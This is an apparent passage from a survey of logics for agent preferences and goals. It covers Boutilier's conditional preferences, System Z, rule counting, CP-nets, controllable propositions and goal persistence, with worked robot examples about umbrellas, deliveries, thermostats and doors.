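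| Meaning | What it implies about rainy worlds | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | She has her umbrella in all of the best ones. | It leaves the car and brings the umbrella, so that she walks. |
| Strict | Every one with an umbrella ranks above every one without. | It brings the umbrella whether she drives or walks. |
| Expected | She has her umbrella in the best of those she expects, where she is on foot. | It brings the car and leaves the umbrella at home. |

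If the user meant an expected preference and the robot treats it as an ideal one, she walks to work in the rain even though the car is outside. If the robot treats it as a strict one and can't find the umbrella, it may search all morning, because arriving very late with an umbrella would rank above arriving on time without one. The opposite mistake can be worse. If the robot treats a supplier's strict preference for on-time deliveries to one customer as an ideal one, a more specific preference, such as saving fuel on long trips, could override it.

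An expected preference depends on which rainy days are normal, and a ranking by desirability doesn't include that information. Boutilier therefore adds a second ranking, which orders worlds by how normal they are. The robot can then bring the umbrella when it knows only that it is raining, and leave it at home when it learns about the car.

### Exceptions that are nobody's loss

More recent work on obligation has run into the same problem. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty. Under the rules of etiquette, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. In a logic like Hansson's, these two rules imply that you ought not to be served asparagus. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception.

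The same form of inference gives the right answer for Arabella. Ideally she calls, and without a ticket she should not call, so ideally she has a ticket. But going without a ticket breaks a duty, while being served asparagus is an ordinary event. A conditional preference does not record this difference, so a robot planning a dinner could strike asparagus off the menu for no reason.

One repair restricts the general rule to meals without asparagus, so that eating asparagus with your fingers can be among the best outcomes. But if it is, the unrestricted rule against eating with your fingers is no longer true of the ranking, and Parent points out that this makes it hard to check whether someone has complied with that rule. His own solution ranks worlds separately by how good and how normal they are. He evaluates the general rule by comparing only the most normal worlds where you eat with your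 fingers with the most normal worlds where you don't, and none of these worlds include asparagus. He also does not count the general rule as broken when someone follows a more specific rule that overrides it, so a proper asparagus dinner is as good as any other proper dinner. His use of normality closely resembles Boutilier's treatment of the umbrella, in which a general statement is about normal circumstances.

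Parent judges that logics based on rankings are particularly good at handling contrary-to-duty obligations, while logics based on explicit rules are better at handling exceptions. In 2014, Horty described combining these strengths as an open problem. A ranking by desirability therefore works well for choosing a second best, but it needs a second ordering when a general preference has harmless exceptions.

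### Chains of alternatives

Some rule-based logics state the second-best option explicitly. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a single rule ranks Alice's options for the afternoon from most to least preferred: if it is Saturday, then visit John, else visit her parents, else watch a film at home. Such chains can also express contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a driver must not cause damage; if she does, she must pay compensation; and if she fails to pay, she faces foreclosure.

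The agent's desires, goal and intentions all come from the same chain. Setting aside conflicts with other rules, every item in Alice's chain is a desire, and the first item is her goal. Her intention is the first item that her beliefs do not rule out. If John is away, her goal is still to visit him, but her intention is to visit her parents. Governatori and colleagues also define a social intention, which must not break any norm. If John is under house arrest and the law forbids visitors, Alice could still go to his house, so her intention is to visit him. Her social intention is to visit her parents, because visiting John would break the law.

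Conditional preferences can express the order of the items in a chain. Ideally Alice visits John; if she does not, ideally she visits her parents; and if she does neither, ideally she watches a film. But a chain also shows that a later item applies because the earlier ones have failed, whereas the condition A in I(B|A) may be a broken duty, a misfortune or an exception, such as being served asparagus. An exception can be a separate rule with priority over the general one, which does not imply that the exceptional situation should be avoided.

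Unlike a ranking, a chain also stops at the least that a person finds acceptable. For Alice that is watching a film, and her chain has no fourth option to fall back on.

However, a chain, like a list of backup plans, leaves out most comparisons between complete outcomes. Alice's chain does not settle whether seeing both John and her parents would be better than seeing John alone. If John is at home but ill, she needs another rule, to stay away or, failing that, to keep the visit short, and she has to decide which rule takes priority. Chains are quick to compute with, though. Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute an agent's goals and intentions grows only in proportion to the size of its set of rules.

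## Building a whole ranking from a few stated preferences

Ten yes-or-no facts give 523,776 pairs of possible worlds, too many for a user to compare by hand. She will instead make a few general statements, like the three about coffee and tea, but these usually fit many different rankings. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot says only that ideally part A arrives and that ideally part B arrives. Both statements are true of any ranking that places the world where both parts arrive above all the others. The other three worlds can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties. Delivering only A is better than delivering nothing in five of these rankings, worse in five, and equally good in three.

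A cautious robot could act only on conclusions that hold in every ranking compatible with what its user said. Boutilier allows for this, but a robot that has lost part B would then have no reason to deliver part A. The alternative is to fill in the rest of the ranking by a fixed method, which requires assumptions about whatever the user left out.

### System Z

Judea Pearl devised System Z in 1990 for reasoning with defaults, which are rules about what is normally true, such as "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly". Conditional preferences follow the same logic as defaults, so Boutilier could use the method unchanged. System Z treats each preference I(B|A) as a rule, "if A, then B". A world breaks the rule if A is true in it and B is false, and confirms the rule if both are true. A world in which A is false does neither.

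The first stage sorts the rules into ranks:

1. Find the rules that some world confirms without breaking any rule in the whole set. These get rank 0.
2. Set the rank 0 rules aside and repeat the test with the rest. Those that pass get rank 1.
3. Continue until every rule has a rank.

Pearl's term for passing the test is that the set of rules "tolerates" the rule, which is a different relation from the toleration T(B|A) between a user and an outcome. The second stage gives each world a level:

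level(w) = 0 if w breaks no rule; otherwise 1 + the highest rank of any rule that w breaks.

The three preferences about drinks show how this works.

- "Ideally coffee" gets rank 0, because a world with coffee and no delay confirms it and breaks nothing.
- "If there is a delay, tea" fails the first round, because every world that confirms it has tea and so breaks the coffee rule. Once the coffee rule is out of the way, tea during a daytime delay passes the test. The rule gets rank 1.
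- "If there is a delay late at night, coffee" fails both rounds, because every world that confirms it breaks the second rule. It gets rank 2.

Prompt coffee breaks no rule, so it is at level 0. Tea breaks the first rule, so it is at level 1, except during a late-night delay, when it also breaks the third rule and falls to level 3. Delayed coffee breaks the second rule, so it is at level 2 at any hour. This is the ranking of all eight worlds in the earlier table.

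The user did not have to say that the late-night rule overrides the rule about delays. An exception always gets a higher rank than the rule it modifies, because no world can confirm the exception without breaking the rule. *What is a Default Priority?* (Boutilier, 1992) contrasts this with older systems of default reasoning, in which users declare which rules have priority. It also shows that the ranks are an imperfect measure of priority. In one example, every world that breaks a certain rank 0 rule also breaks a rule of rank 1, so the rank 0 rule has a higher priority than its rank indicates. A better measure of a rule's priority is the level of the best world that breaks it.

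The sorting also detects contradictions. If some rules remain and none of them passes the test, no ranking that includes all the possible worlds can satisfy them. This happens in the first round for the user who wants her umbrella in the rain, wants to be without it if she drives, and would rather drive when it rains. The number of tests depends on the number of rules rather than the number of worlds. Twenty rules need at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 tests, though a single test can be slow if the rules are complicated formulas. The robot can then work out any world's level from the list of rules, without storing the other worlds.

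### Losing one wish and then the rest

System Z ranks a world only by the highest-ranked rule it breaks, so it gives no guidance once a part is lost. The rules "ideally A arrives" and "ideally B arrives" both get rank 0, because the world with both parts confirms each rule and breaks neither. Every other world breaks at least one rule and goes to level 1. So once B is lost, delivering A ranks no better than delivering nothing. Of the 13 possible orderings of the three worse worlds, System Z produces the one in which they all tie, so the owner again has a yes-or-no goal.

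The same thing happens with any number of independent wishes, because they all get rank 0. It even affects wishes unrelated to the lost part. Suppose the owner has also told the robot that ideally the doors stay undamaged. With B gone, the robot is at level 1 whatever it does, so driving through a door doesn't put it at a worse level.

Giving goals different ranks does not always separate the outcomes. *A Rank Based Description Language for Qualitative Preferences* (Brewka, 2004) gives an example with five goals, in which a, b and c are more important than d and e. One outcome achieves a and d, and another achieves only d and e. System Z ranks the two outcomes equally because each misses at least one of the more important goals, even though the second misses all three.

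A defender of System Z can reply that the owner never said what she would want if B were lost. She can add "if B does not arrive, ideally A does" and "if A does not arrive, ideally B does". Both rules fail the first round and pass the second, so they get rank 1. A world with neither part now drops to level 2, below the worlds with one part. But this repair is laborious when there are many wishes. With ten, she would need 5,110 statements to cover each wish under each combination of the other nine that might fail.

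### Counting broken rules

A simpler repair is to rank worlds by how many rules they break. With the two original wishes, a world where both parts are delivered scores 0, a world with only one part delivered scores 1, and a world with neither scores 2. A robot that cannot find B therefore still has a reason to deliver A, without any further instructions.

When there are exceptions, we need the ranks again. The three rules of the homeowner replacing her boiler are "old boiler out", "new boiler in", and "if the new boiler is not in, the old one stays". If the new boiler fails to arrive, removing the old one breaks the second and third rules, and leaving it breaks the first and second, so a plain count gives a tie. But the third rule has rank 1 and the others have rank 0. If we count the broken rules of the highest rank first, and look at lower ranks only to settle ties, leaving the old boiler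 in place wins.

Brewka shows that this rank-by-rank count preserves every strict ranking that System Z makes between two worlds, so it can only change the order of worlds that System Z left tied.

The changes rest on assumptions that may be wrong, such as that rules of the same rank are equally important. If part B is behind a locked door, the robot can break the door to get it, or leave the door intact and do without B. Each option violates one rule, so counting violations ranks them as equally good, and few owners would agree. Some systems give each rule its own weight, but someone has to supply the weights.

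The count also depends on how the user words her wishes. If she lists B's casing and B's motor separately, losing B counts twice as much as losing A. If she asks for "both parts" in a single statement, having only A counts the same as having neither. Lehmann, in *Another perspective on default reasoning*, accepts this sensitivity to wording in a closely related method, the lexicographic closure. That method is NP-hard, so there is no known way to compute it quickly in every case.

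Finally, counting assumes that each wish is worth satisfying on its own. The homeowner may forget to mention that the old boiler should stay if there is no replacement. Counting then ranks removing it above keeping it, because removing it breaks one wish instead of two. System Z treats a cold house and an old boiler as equally bad, which is also wrong but gives the robot no reason to remove the boiler.

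A more cautious method, set inclusion, compares which rules two worlds break instead of how many. One world is better than another of the same rank structure only if, at the highest rank where they differ, the rules it breaks are a proper subset of the rules the other breaks. The three methods order the deliveries as follows:

| Outcome | System Z | Counting | Set inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | level 0 | level 0 | best |
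| Part A only | level 1 | level 1 | between best and worst, not comparable with B only |
| Part B only | level 1 | level 1 | between best and worst, not comparable with A only |
| Neither part | level 1 | level 2 | worst |

Set inclusion gives the robot a reason to deliver A without assuming that A and B matter equally. But the robot would still take out the old boiler, because set inclusion also treats each wish as worth satisfying on its own.

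### All else being equal

Wellman and Doyle derive the same order of deliveries from a different interpretation of wishes. They read "ideally A arrives" as a comparison between worlds that differ only in whether A arrives.

Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, use the example of someone who wants high pay and short hours. The all-else-equal reading compares high and low pay only when the hours are the same. She can therefore still say that she would accept long hours in exchange for high pay, which the absolute reading of her two goals would not allow.

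Formally, each world is a pair (γ, x) or (not-γ, x), where γ is the proposition in question and x describes everything else. γ is a goal if (γ, x) is at least as good as (not-γ, x) for every x that makes both worlds possible. It is a strict goal if, in addition, (γ, x) is better than (not-γ, x) for at least one such x. When there are several goals, one world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and the two agree on everything the goals do not cover.

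We can rank one world above another without weighting the goals if it meets every goal the other meets and at least one more. This rule orders a smaller share of pairs as the number of goals grows. If worlds differ only in which of two independent goals they meet, it orders five of the six pairs. With ten goals, it orders 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or about 11%.

What counts as a goal also depends on how we describe the worlds. Wellman and Doyle illustrate this with three facts: whether I am wearing a raincoat, whether I am out in the rain, and whether my dog has fleas. I prefer to wear the raincoat when I am out in the rain and not to wear it otherwise. Under this description, neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, since each is worse in some circumstances. But suppose we replace "I am out in the rain" with two other facts, "I am wearing a raincoat and am not in the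 rain" and "I am wearing no raincoat and am not in the rain". When I am not in the rain, taking off the coat now changes these other facts too, so all else is no longer equal. Only the comparisons in the rain remain, so wearing a raincoat becomes a goal. A different description would make going without one a goal. Using a list of facts that can occur in every combination prevents this, because whatever is a goal under such a list is a goal under every other description.

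When a preference depends on circumstances, such as whether it is raining, Wellman and Doyle suggest either stating the more basic goal, "I am dry", or considering only the worlds in which it rains.

Boutilier objects that the condition is very strong and probably rarely holds, since a single exception, such as the user's preference for tea during a daytime delay, violates it. His own conditional preferences require only that the preferred outcome be better when all else is normal.

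Adding conditions to the preferences can answer much of this objection. The coffee drinker prefers coffee, all else being equal, when there is no delay, and tea when there is a delay in the daytime. Stating preferences this way takes more care than saying "ideally coffee" and adding exceptions later, but each statement then holds in every world where its condition is true, so the robot does not have to judge whether circumstances are normal.

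Boutilier himself later worked with this reading in *Reasoning with Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier et al., 1999), which proposed a graph for storing such preferences. Later work calls this graph a CP-net. Each node is a feature of the world. If preferences about one feature depend on the value of another, an arrow runs from the second, called a parent, to the first. A table at each node gives the feature's preferred value for every combination of its parents' values. Twenty yes-or-no features with at most two parents each need no more than 80 table rows in total, although they describe over a million worlds.

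Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, in *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents*, give the example of a person who prefers a nearby holiday. If she stays nearby, she prefers to drive, and if she goes far away, she prefers to fly. These three preferences put all four possible trips in order, from best to worst:

1. nearby by car
2. nearby by plane
3. far away by plane
4. far away by car

The travel preferences put the first trip above the second and the third above the fourth. The preference for a nearby place, applied to the two trips by plane, puts the second above the third. System Z would tie the second and third trips because each breaks one rule of rank 0.

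In a CP-net, therefore, the parent feature matters more than the feature that depends on it. The holidaymaker may not have meant this. She might find a short flight to a nearby town so absurd that she would rather go abroad. Her preference for a nearby holiday then does not hold with all else equal, and the designer has to notice this and ask her for a different statement.

Comparing two worlds in a CP-net can also require the agent to search for a sequence of changes from the worse world to the better, each setting one feature to a value the user prefers. Boutilier et al. found search methods that work well when the graph has a simple shape, such as a chain or a tree. McGeachie and Doyle's *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* instead converts all-else-equal preferences into a utility function, so that a program can compare two worlds by computing a number for each. But the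 utility function orders every pair of worlds, including those that the user's statements left open.

### What the user did not mention

Every method so far must also deal with facts the user never mentioned. In Boutilier's example, a robot's only instruction is to paint any part that has a blemish. To paint, it must move a piece of equipment to one of three places, and no one has told it which are acceptable. The user might have a preference about any of them, so the robot cannot prove that any move is allowed, and if it needed proof before acting, it would do nothing.

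System Z resolves this by ranking every world as high as the stated preferences allow. The worlds in which the blemished part gets painted all tie for best, so the robot can move the equipment anywhere. This assumes that the user has no preferences except those that follow from what she said. Boutilier calls this assumption "only preferring", and rule counting relies on it too.

He argues for this assumption from the meaning of the instruction. The agent may bring about any of the best available worlds, and the user has said only that the part is painted in those worlds. If the method excluded some painted worlds, such as those with the equipment in the third place, it would impose a requirement the user never stated. The assumption leaves the agent with as few requirements as possible.

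According to Boutilier, Sek-Wah Tan and Judea Pearl preferred to assume that worlds tend towards indifference rather than towards the top of the ranking. In Tan and Pearl's *Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994), users attach a degree to each desire, and more specific desires override more general ones. Boutilier replies that a ranking has no neutral point for worlds to tend towards, and that any assumption other than his own would shrink the set of best worlds. The second claim is too strong, because assuming the robot is indifferent between the three places would leave the set unchanged. His argument rules out only assumptions that favour one place over another without a reason.

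There may be a good reason, though, that the user never thought to mention. Suppose the third place is in front of a fire exit. No person in the workshop would put equipment there, so she has not forbidden the robot to do it. Under System Z, her silence counts as indifference, and a blocked exit ranks equal to a clear one. The more an agent can do, the more such effects it can cause, and the less likely it is that its user has thought of them all. The list of basic statements may also leave out the exit, and then no assumption about preferences can distinguish a blocked exit from a clear one.

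The all-else-equal reading avoids this mistake but leads to the opposite one. Wellman and Doyle point out that achieving a goal does not always make things better on balance, because it may bring unwelcome changes. They also warn that when a planner breaks a goal into smaller goals, these may have undesirable side effects that are not apparent from the original goal. Under their definition, the robot could not conclude that a painted part and a blocked exit are better than an unpainted part and a clear exit, because more than the paint has changed. But painting always requires moving the equipment, so all else is never equal and the robot never has sufficient reason to paint anything.

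One could also rank worlds by the stated preferences first, then break ties among the best worlds by choosing the one that changes least of what the user did not mention. Boutilier compares unstated preferences with the frame problem, the difficulty of describing what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. The usual answer to the frame problem is to assume that whatever the description omits stays the same. "Only preferring" makes the weaker assumption that whatever the user omits does not matter. A robot that tried to keep unmentioned things the same would avoid the fire exit, at least if the other two places required less disruption, and it would never break a door for no reason.

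This tie-breaking rule is reasonable because people have usually arranged their surroundings roughly as they want them. The exit, for example, is clear because somebody keeps it clear. But some things are not as they should be, and some unmentioned changes are harmless or even welcome. The designer also has to decide how to measure the size of a change, and if she counts changed facts, the result will again depend on how she has written the list. Since the rule only settles ties, it will not stop the robot from blocking the exit if there is nowhere else for the equipment and the instruction to paint still applies, so the user has to mention the exit to prevent this.

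### Incomparable outcomes

Set inclusion and the all-else-equal reading both leave some pairs of worlds unordered. The result is a partial order, which is transitive like a ranking but allows some worlds to be incomparable. There may then be no world that is at least as good as all the others, so an agent with a partial order looks for a world that no available alternative beats.

Brewka gives the example of a couple choosing between six films. They both prefer comedies to action films and action films to tragedies, and each has favourite actors. It is her birthday, so her favourites come first and his are used only to break ties. They consider the type of film and the actors equally important, so one film beats another only if it is at least as good in both respects and better in one. Two films remain unbeaten: a comedy with two of her favourite actors, and an action film with the same two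 actors and one of his favourites. The comedy is better in type and the action film in cast, and the couple have no preference about how to trade type against cast.

As with the pyramids and the panda, this is not a tie. Adding one of his lesser favourite actors to the comedy would improve it but not settle the choice, because the action film would still have the better cast.

If a pair of worlds is still unordered, the designer can ask the user about it. If the user has a view she hasn't expressed, one question will reveal it. If she has none, pressing her for an answer will produce an arbitrary preference, which the agent will then treat like any other.

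### Learning the order from comparisons

A user can compare pairs of outcomes and let a program infer her preferences, rather than describe them in general terms herself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a family of methods that train AI systems on people's judgements, often works this way. According to *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025), most of these methods assume that a numerical reward can represent the person's preferences, which implies that any two outcomes are comparable. The paper's method does not make this assumption.

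Their example is a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids in a garden. Its battery is limited, it cannot pollinate in the rain, and it must stop when it meets a bird, so it may not finish. Its supervisor cares about the order of events as well as the final result:

- Best of all, it pollinates tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower.
- In the middle are two outcomes that she finds incomparable: it pollinates two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids, or it pollinates only tulips.
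- Worst of all, it pollinates nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids.

The program receives pairs of event sequences, each labeled to show whether the supervisor prefers one, finds them equally good, or finds them incomparable. It first groups all sequences that are equally good, directly or through a chain of comparisons, and orders the groups by the strict preferences between their members. It then builds a finite automaton, a machine that reads a sequence one event at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The first version has a state for every beginning of a sequence in the data. The program merges states one pair at a time and rejects any merger that would put sequences from different groups into the same state. The resulting small automaton can also classify sequences that nobody has compared.

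Finding the smallest machine that fits an arbitrary set of comparisons is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. But Rahmani and Fu prove that their program recovers the supervisor's preferences exactly and in a reasonable time if the comparisons are informative enough. The comparisons must cover every transition of the true machine, supply evidence that its states differ, and determine how all the sampled sequences relate to each other.

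To test this, Rahmani and Fu generated ten random samples of flower sequences for each sample size. In one experiment they compared each sequence with a third of the others in its sample, and in another with half. The table gives the number of samples, out of ten, from which the program learned exactly the right preferences.

| Sequences in the sample | Each compared with a third | Each compared with half |
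|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 9 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

Making more comparisons per sequence clearly helped, but adding sequences did not always help when each was compared with only a third of the rest. In that experiment, every sample of 300 or more sequences that failed the conditions failed because its comparisons left some relations between sequences undetermined.

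A real person would struggle to supply this many comparisons. With 200 sequences, each compared with half of its possible partners, a sample contains about 10,000 comparisons even if we count each pair only once. That is for a supervisor with just four groups of outcomes. Many answers would follow from others, so a program that chose its questions carefully could ask far fewer. In these experiments, a program rather than a person produced the comparisons, using the correct machine and making no mistakes. One mistaken "equally good" would merge two whole groups, so the method would need a way to tolerate errors before it could rely on human answers.

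Boutilier raised a similar concern about learning in 1994. Users do not want to sit through hundreds or thousands of trials before an agent is useful, so they should also be able to tell it what they prefer. The two approaches work well together, because general statements can fix most of the order and comparisons can fill the gaps. If the owner wants part A and part B, set inclusion ranks getting both first and getting neither last. She then only has to say whether she would rather have part A or part B.

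## Deciding what is out of reach

An agent that aims for the best world consistent with everything it knows will often do nothing, because some of the facts it knows are ones it should change. If a robot knows that a door is unpainted, the door is unpainted in every world consistent with its knowledge, including the best one. Before the robot can choose a fallback, it has to separate the facts it can change from those it can't.

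### What an agent can change

Boutilier sorts the basic statements into those the agent can make true or false at will and those over which it has no power, such as statements about the weather. He assumes that each action changes one statement and leaves the others alone. If we use "circumstances" for the truth values of all the statements beyond the agent's power, his three terms for propositions are as follows:

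- A proposition is controllable if, in all circumstances, the agent can make it true and can also make it false. A robot that can fetch coffee and tea controls "the user has coffee or tea".
- A proposition is influenceable if there are at least some circumstances in which the agent can do both. "It is dry or the user has tea" is true on a dry day whatever the robot does, but on a wet day it depends on whether the robot brings tea.
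- A proposition is uninfluenceable if there are no such circumstances. "It will rain" is an example.

Every controllable proposition is therefore also influenceable.

### The office before the user arrives

In Boutilier's example, a robot prepares an office for its user. It can bring coffee, bring tea, and set the thermostat high or low. If it is raining when she arrives, she wants tea and a high thermostat. Otherwise she wants coffee and a low one. The drink matters more to her than the temperature, and she doesn't mind getting the other drink as well. Her preferences put the possible worlds on four levels:

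| Level | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tea, thermostat high | coffee, thermostat low |
| 1 | tea, thermostat low | coffee, thermostat high |
| 2 | no tea, thermostat high | no coffee, thermostat low |
| 3 | no tea, thermostat low | no coffee, thermostat high |

One morning the robot knows that the sky is overcast, the thermostat is low, and there is no coffee or tea in the office. It normally rains when it is overcast, so the robot expects rain. Only one world is consistent with all of this, and the robot is already in it. If it aims for the best world consistent with what it knows and expects, it will leave the thermostat low and bring nothing to drink. The user then comes in from the rain, and the outcome is at level 3.

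The mistake comes from a trivial law of the logic, I(A|A), which holds because A is true in all of the best A-worlds. Any fact the robot puts into the condition therefore counts as ideal.

Boutilier corrects this by holding fixed only what the agent cannot influence. The robot keeps "it is overcast" and "it will rain", and sets aside what it knows about the thermostat and the drinks. The best rainy worlds are at level 0, so it makes tea and turns the thermostat up. The same method also gives the fallbacks. If there is no tea in the building, that fact is also held fixed. The best remaining worlds are at level 2, and the robot should still turn up the heating. If the thermostat is stuck on low instead, the best it can do is tea in a cold office, at level 1.

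The robot should not set facts aside too soon, however, because a fact it can change may be evidence about one it can't. In an earlier version of the example, Boutilier describes a user who normally wants the thermostat low. If the robot finds it set high, she probably turned it up herself and wants it that way. A robot that ignored the setting from the start would assume she wants it low and turn it down. The robot should first infer what she wants from everything it knows, and only then ignore the setting. If it also knows that she stayed at home that morning, the caretaker probably turned the thermostat up, so the robot should turn it down after all.

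### Complete-knowledge goals

These two steps lead to Boutilier's definition of a goal. Let F be the set of uninfluenceable propositions among all the things the agent knows or expects. A proposition B is a complete-knowledge goal if it meets two conditions:

1. I(B|F) holds, so B is true in all of the best worlds that agree with F.
2. B is controllable.

The second condition prevents the weather from counting as one of the robot's goals. Under the first condition alone, rain would be a goal, because it rains in all of the best rainy worlds. The name reflects an assumption that the agent knows, or can presume, whether each basic statement outside its control is true. Without that knowledge, the agent may not be able to tell which action leads to the best world.

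A goal in this sense is something that must be true for the agent to do as well as possible, but achieving one goal may not be enough. On a rainy morning, "she has tea" is a goal. "She has coffee or tea" is also a goal, because it follows from the first and the robot controls it. The robot could achieve this second goal by bringing only coffee, which would be the wrong drink. Boutilier therefore looks for a set of actions that achieves all the goals, and he proves that a set does this exactly when it guarantees one of the best worlds that F allows. In the office, making tea and turning up the thermostat is enough.

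### Choosing a goal before planning for it

The office robot had a ready-made list of the things it could control. Boutilier points out that an agent faces a circular problem when it tries to compile such a list itself. It needs a goal before it can plan, but which goal it should adopt depends on what it can achieve, and it may not know whether it can achieve something until it has tried to find a plan. The plan may also affect other things it cares about.

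An agent could avoid the circularity by working out in advance how to achieve every proposition in every situation, but it would then need a table as unmanageable as Ginsberg's.

Boutilier suggests starting from a rough notion of ability. To treat tea as controllable, the robot needs only some idea that it could construct a plan for making tea without upsetting its other goals. It may have a stored routine with a few details to fill in, for example. Choosing goals and planning then form a loop:

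1. The agent derives a goal from the ranking, the fixed facts and its rough list of abilities.
2. The planner looks for a concrete way to achieve the goal.
3. If the planner finds one, the agent carries it out. If not, it reports that the goal is infeasible.
4. The agent adds this to the fixed facts and derives a new goal.

Suppose the kettle is on the top floor, the thermostat is in the basement, and the robot has time for only one trip. Its list of abilities includes making tea and setting the thermostat, so on a rainy morning it adopts both as goals. The planner finds that the robot cannot do both. The best remaining rainy worlds are at level 1, so the robot makes tea and leaves the heating alone.

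Boutilier expects the agent to need few rounds of this if its rough judgements are mostly accurate. Each failure rules out at least one combination of controllable statements, so the loop must end, but it could take many rounds because ten statements have 1,024 combinations. How quickly the agent finds a feasible goal depends on how specific the planner's reports are. If the only controllable statements are about tea, coffee and the thermostat, "there is no tea" eliminates four of the eight combinations, while "tea, no coffee and a high thermostat is infeasible" eliminates one.

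The loop corrects errors in the list of abilities only when the list is too optimistic, because then the planner fails and the agent tries something else. If the list is too pessimistic, nothing reveals the mistake. A robot that treats tea as unavailable because the tin is usually empty will never plan to get tea, so it will never learn that there is a full tin next door. Designers therefore have a reason to include doubtful abilities in the list, even though this wastes some planning. They also need to distinguish a planner that has shown a goal to be infeasible from one that has run out of time, because the agent should not treat an unfinished search as proof of infeasibility.

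Even a correct report of failure can mean either that the goal was physically impossible or that the agent lacked the plans to reach it. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) separates what is physically feasible for an agent from what it can do with its library of plans. In the paper's example, two players compete to bring a piece of gold to a depot. One of them starts closer to the gold and can win by fetching it first, but only if her library has plans for moving around, picking up gold and depositing it. Without the plans for picking it up, she may lose a game she could physically have won. A robot choosing a fallback today can treat a missing plan like a physical obstacle, but its owner would want to know which one stopped it, because she can add a plan to the library.

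The assumption that each action changes only one statement also causes errors. If boiling the kettle steams up the windows, the robot's list of abilities won't include that effect. *From conditional oughts to qualitative decision theory* instead adds a graph of causal relationships to the agent's beliefs so that the agent can work out the consequences of a sequence of actions. This makes the judgement of ability more accurate, but someone has to supply the graph.

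### The door that nobody can unsand

In Boutilier's model, an agent that can make a basic statement true can also make it false. In *Distribution of Goals Addressed to a Group of Agents*, Cholvy and Garion (2003) object that a robot that can sand a door could then also unsand it.

They solve this by treating a statement and its negation separately. An agent controls "the door is sanded" if it can make the statement true when it is false and keep it true when it is true. The agent may still not control "the door is not sanded". A known fact is fixed if the agent cannot bring about its opposite from the present situation. A robot with sandpaper can sand a door but cannot undo the sanding, so for that robot a sanded door is a fixed fact and an unsanded one is not.

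Suppose the user wants the door lacquered if it is sanded and free of lacquer if it is not, and the door is already sanded. Under Boutilier's definition, the robot controls whether the door is sanded, so it sets aside the fact that the door is already sanded and is left with both conditional goals. It could satisfy both by unsanding the door and leaving it bare. Under Cholvy and Garion's definition, the sanding is fixed, so the robot's goal is to lacquer the door.

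Boutilier's loop would catch this error, since a planner given the goal of unsanding a door would report failure. But the designer knew from the start that this was impossible, and Cholvy and Garion's method lets her specify that. Their distinction also helps show a risk in settling for a less preferred outcome. Suppose the user most wants an unsanded door with wallpaper, and a robot that can't find the wallpaper sands and lacquers the door instead. If the wallpaper turns up an hour later, the best outcome is permanently out of reach. Neither definition accounts for this risk, because both cover only what is fixed now, not what the fallback will fix.

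### What others have agreed to do

Cholvy and Garion extend their method to a group of agents that share the same beliefs and receive their tasks from a central authority. The group controls whatever any of its members controls. What each agent should do also depends on what the others have committed to bring about or committed not to bring about.

In their example, a sanded door should have lacquer and no wallpaper, and an unsanded door should have wallpaper and no lacquer. The door starts bare and unsanded. One agent, the lacquerer, can apply or remove lacquer. The other, the paperhanger, can sand the door and can put up or remove wallpaper. Nothing is fixed yet, so the group's goal is either lacquer or wallpaper but not both. Neither agent gets a task from this goal, because the right finish depends on whether the paperhanger sands the door.

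If the paperhanger commits to not sanding, the group can assume the door will never be sanded. The paperhanger's goal is then to put up wallpaper, and the lacquerer's is to keep the door free of lacquer. The lacquerer has lost no abilities, but a sanded and lacquered door is now out of its reach because the paperhanger won't sand.

Treating a promise as a fixed fact could let an agent get out of work by refusing to do it, much as Arabella could get out of buying a ticket by predicting that she would not call. Cholvy and Garion prevent this by requiring all commitments to be consistent with the group's goals. If the user had said that ideally the door is sanded, sanding would be a group goal, and the paperhanger would have to reconsider its refusal. The method detects such conflicts but doesn't resolve them.

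Cholvy and Garion prove that if the group's goal is a single statement or a list of statements that must all be true, each statement becomes a task for at least one agent. This is not guaranteed for an either-or goal, as in the door example before the paperhanger commits itself. Two agents with the same ability may receive the same task.

### When to give up

Cohen and Levesque define an intention in terms of a persistent goal, which the agent pursues until it has achieved the goal, knows that the goal is impossible, or finds that the goal is no longer relevant. A robot with a persistent goal of delivering parts A and B by 5 PM would stop when both parts have arrived, when it learns that someone has destroyed B, or when the customer cancels the order.

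A robot that can't find part B seldom knows that B is impossible to find. If it follows the rule strictly and keeps searching until it does know, it may search until 5 PM, when the goal becomes impossible, and by then A is late as well. Cohen and Levesque's conditions keep an agent from giving up at the first difficulty, but an agent with a good fallback sometimes needs to give up sooner than they allow.

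Whether an agent deletes a blocked goal or only suspends it also affects what it pursues later. *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) describes an agent who wants, in order of priority, always to be rich, to get a PhD at some point, and always to be happy. She knows that a PhD is incompatible with either of the other goals, but that she can be both rich and happy. At each step she goes down the list and adopts every goal compatible with what she knows and with the goals she has already adopted. At first she pursues wealth and happiness, and the PhD is inactive. Then she goes bankrupt. Always being rich is now impossible, so she adopts the PhD, and happiness becomes inactive because it conflicts with a goal of higher priority. If she had deleted the PhD when it was first blocked, she would now pursue only happiness, even though she ranks the PhD above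 it.

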